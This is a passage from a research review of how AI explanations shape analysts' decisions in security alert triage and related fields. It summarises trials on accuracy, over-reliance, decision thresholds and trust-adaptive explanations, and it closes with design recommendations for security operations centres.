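| Accuracy on true positives | 84.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on true negatives | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on false positives | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Accuracy on false negatives | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |

All three versions included SHAP values and none recommended an answer, so the study compares short explanations with long ones and has no condition without an explanation. Showing only selected features led to 11 more correct decisions out of 52, seven of them on false positives. When people saw every feature, they were right much less often but trusted the explanations slightly more, at 5.23 against 4.95.

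Everyone used the third version last, so fatigue may explain why the improvement disappeared. Participants also said it felt like using two versions of the assistant, which sometimes disagreed. The result is a good reason to start with a short list of indicators, but the trial had 13 participants, nearly all beginners, so it can't show that experienced analysts should lose access to the other indicators.

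*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each format. The counterfactual format sometimes included a slider for trying other values. The combined format showed a confidence bar, and users could open a written reason below it.

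| Format | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

The combined and counterfactual formats both gave significantly higher accuracy than the other two, but didn't differ significantly from each other. Every group saw an explanation, so the study can't show that any format is better than none. Rajhans also doesn't separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. If most of the AI's recommendations were correct, a more persuasive format would raise accuracy just by getting more people to agree with them. Rajhans describes the changed decisions as "justified", but the measure counts every change, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

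The written reasons always followed the order of observation, reasoning and conclusion. Rajhans didn't compare them with text that mixed the three, so the study doesn't show whether separating them helped. The tasks were also much quicker than real triage. Each alert took about 20 seconds, while Moosmann and colleagues allowed five minutes. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises caution because of the small sample.

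### Whether reasons make a wrong verdict more persuasive

An experiment outside security tested the effect of an AI's recommendation separately from the effect of its reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes the experiment, in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. They worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The rationale made the recommendation more persuasive without making the decisions more accurate. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* adds that people who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow advice to reject an entry, and so rejected more good ones.

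This resembles the Microsoft trial, in which wrong clearances easily misled aware analysts but wrong alarms did not measurably mislead them. This may be because accepting a rejection or a clearance saves effort by ending work on the case. If so, explanations for dismissing an alert need more checking than explanations for raising one.

Researchers rarely test explanations that accompany wrong verdicts, even in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies, of which only six explicitly tested effects on safety. Two of the six found a benefit, and both used designs meant to slow doctors down or show them contrasting explanations. In another, clinicians accepted the wrong classification in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.

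### Evidence before or instead of a verdict

Some designs leave out the AI's recommendation and show people only the evidence. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 members of the public, who decided whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI assistance was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with no AI, with a recommendation, and with evidence alone. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present.

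Benk and Miller measured this with two quantities:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases they accept, and Z converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. d′ measures how well the person tells the two kinds of case apart, and c measures how much evidence they demand. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 alerts, ten of them real. One escalates 80% of the real alerts and 20% of the harmless ones, and the other escalates 90% and 34%. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, but c is 0 for the first and about −0.4 for the second. The second analyst catches nine real incidents instead of eight, but wrongly escalates about 337 alerts instead of 198.

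In the experiment, recommendations lowered the decision threshold, c, by 0.19 to 0.34, with the largest drop when people also saw an explanation. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which wasn't significant. People who knew the task better were better at telling the cases apart, but their knowledge didn't affect their thresholds. Decisions took 48.5 seconds each with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. A lower threshold can be useful when a missed attack is very expensive, but the company should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of the screen design.

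An explanation can also show the arguments on both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 members of the public to report illegal posts and choose which German law each post broke. One version of the software highlighted a single law and gave a reason. Another listed arguments for and against several laws, without choosing one.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw both sides chose the right law, compared with 46% of those who saw one verdict, even though the team had given both groups comparatively strong arguments for the wrong law. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that wasn't significant, and the median decision took 236 seconds instead of 204. The benefit was smallest when the AI suggested an obviously irrelevant law, because most people noticed that anyway. Seeing both sides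 also didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports.

If the small loss on correct answers is real, showing both sides produces more correct decisions overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. At that rate, the 28-point gain when the AI is wrong balances the 4.7-point loss when it is right. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following a wrong verdict does more damage than rejecting a right one, showing both sides would be better even at lower error rates.

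### Adapting explanations to trust

People's trust in a system changes as they use it and affects which mistakes they make. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave AI advice to laypeople answering science questions and to doctors making diagnoses. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

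Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the explanations to each person's trust in the AI. When trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI added reasons why its advice might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. When trust was below 5, it added reasons in favour of its advice, which reduced wrongful rejection by 13–31%. Showing either kind of explanation constantly helped less and sometimes did harm. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was thinking had no clear benefit.

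This would be hard to copy in a SOC. The participants learned the correct answer after every question and then rated their trust, but analysts may never find out whether a dismissed alert was a real attack. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, none of their methods identified high or low trust reliably. A company would also have to keep the same evidence on record for everyone, even if their screens showed different parts of it first.

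Pauses are easier to introduce, but at the average of 3,832 alerts a day that Rastogi and colleagues cite, pausing ten seconds for each would take more than ten and a half hours a day. Pauses make more sense for actions such as locking an account or closing an alert about a critical system.

### Design choices for security teams

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on the public or on doctors, not on security staff. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, do address security alerts, but with simulated analysts. They recommend escalating an alert when its probability of being an attack reaches

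cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the limit for acting on an alert is a 1/11 probability of attack, or about 9%. Simulated analysts who saw unadjusted confidence scores missed more attacks, but only because they were programmed to wait for a score of 70%. The formula is sound if the probabilities are accurate, but it is still unknown whether displaying it changes what real analysts do.

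The Microsoft trial gives the firmest guidance for a SOC, which is that analysts who can see a verdict and a plausible justification do not reliably catch wrongly cleared alerts. Some checks of cleared alerts should therefore hide the verdict and justification until the analyst has decided. For the download alert, the analyst would first see the 480 log entries, the usual number of files and the address history, and would see the score and the label "possible data theft" only after deciding.

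It is also reasonable to put innocent explanations beside the suspicious indicators, to show a few indicators first with the rest one click away, and to leave out the verdict entirely. The evidence for all three is promising but comes mostly from people outside security. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a similar approach in a working SOC, where an assistant gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst. Experienced analysts could choose whether to use it during the last four months of the study, so their experience shows that the design is workable but not that it improves accuracy.

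Other common recommendations rest mainly on what staff say they want. These include giving junior and senior analysts different explanations, and giving more detail on how the model works to those who ask for it. Such changes may well make a tool more pleasant to use, and staff are unlikely to use a tool they dislike.

None of these experiments tested a record that labels observations and inferences separately. The case for such a record is that it lets people check each claim, but nobody has measured how much this improves their decisions. A company could measure it by adding old alerts whose outcomes are known, including some with wrong verdicts, to analysts' normal work and comparing two versions of the record. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Microsoft's 46% against 17%, it would need about 40 decisions on wrong verdicts for each version. To have the same chance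 of detecting a difference between 30% and 20%, it would need about 290 for each.
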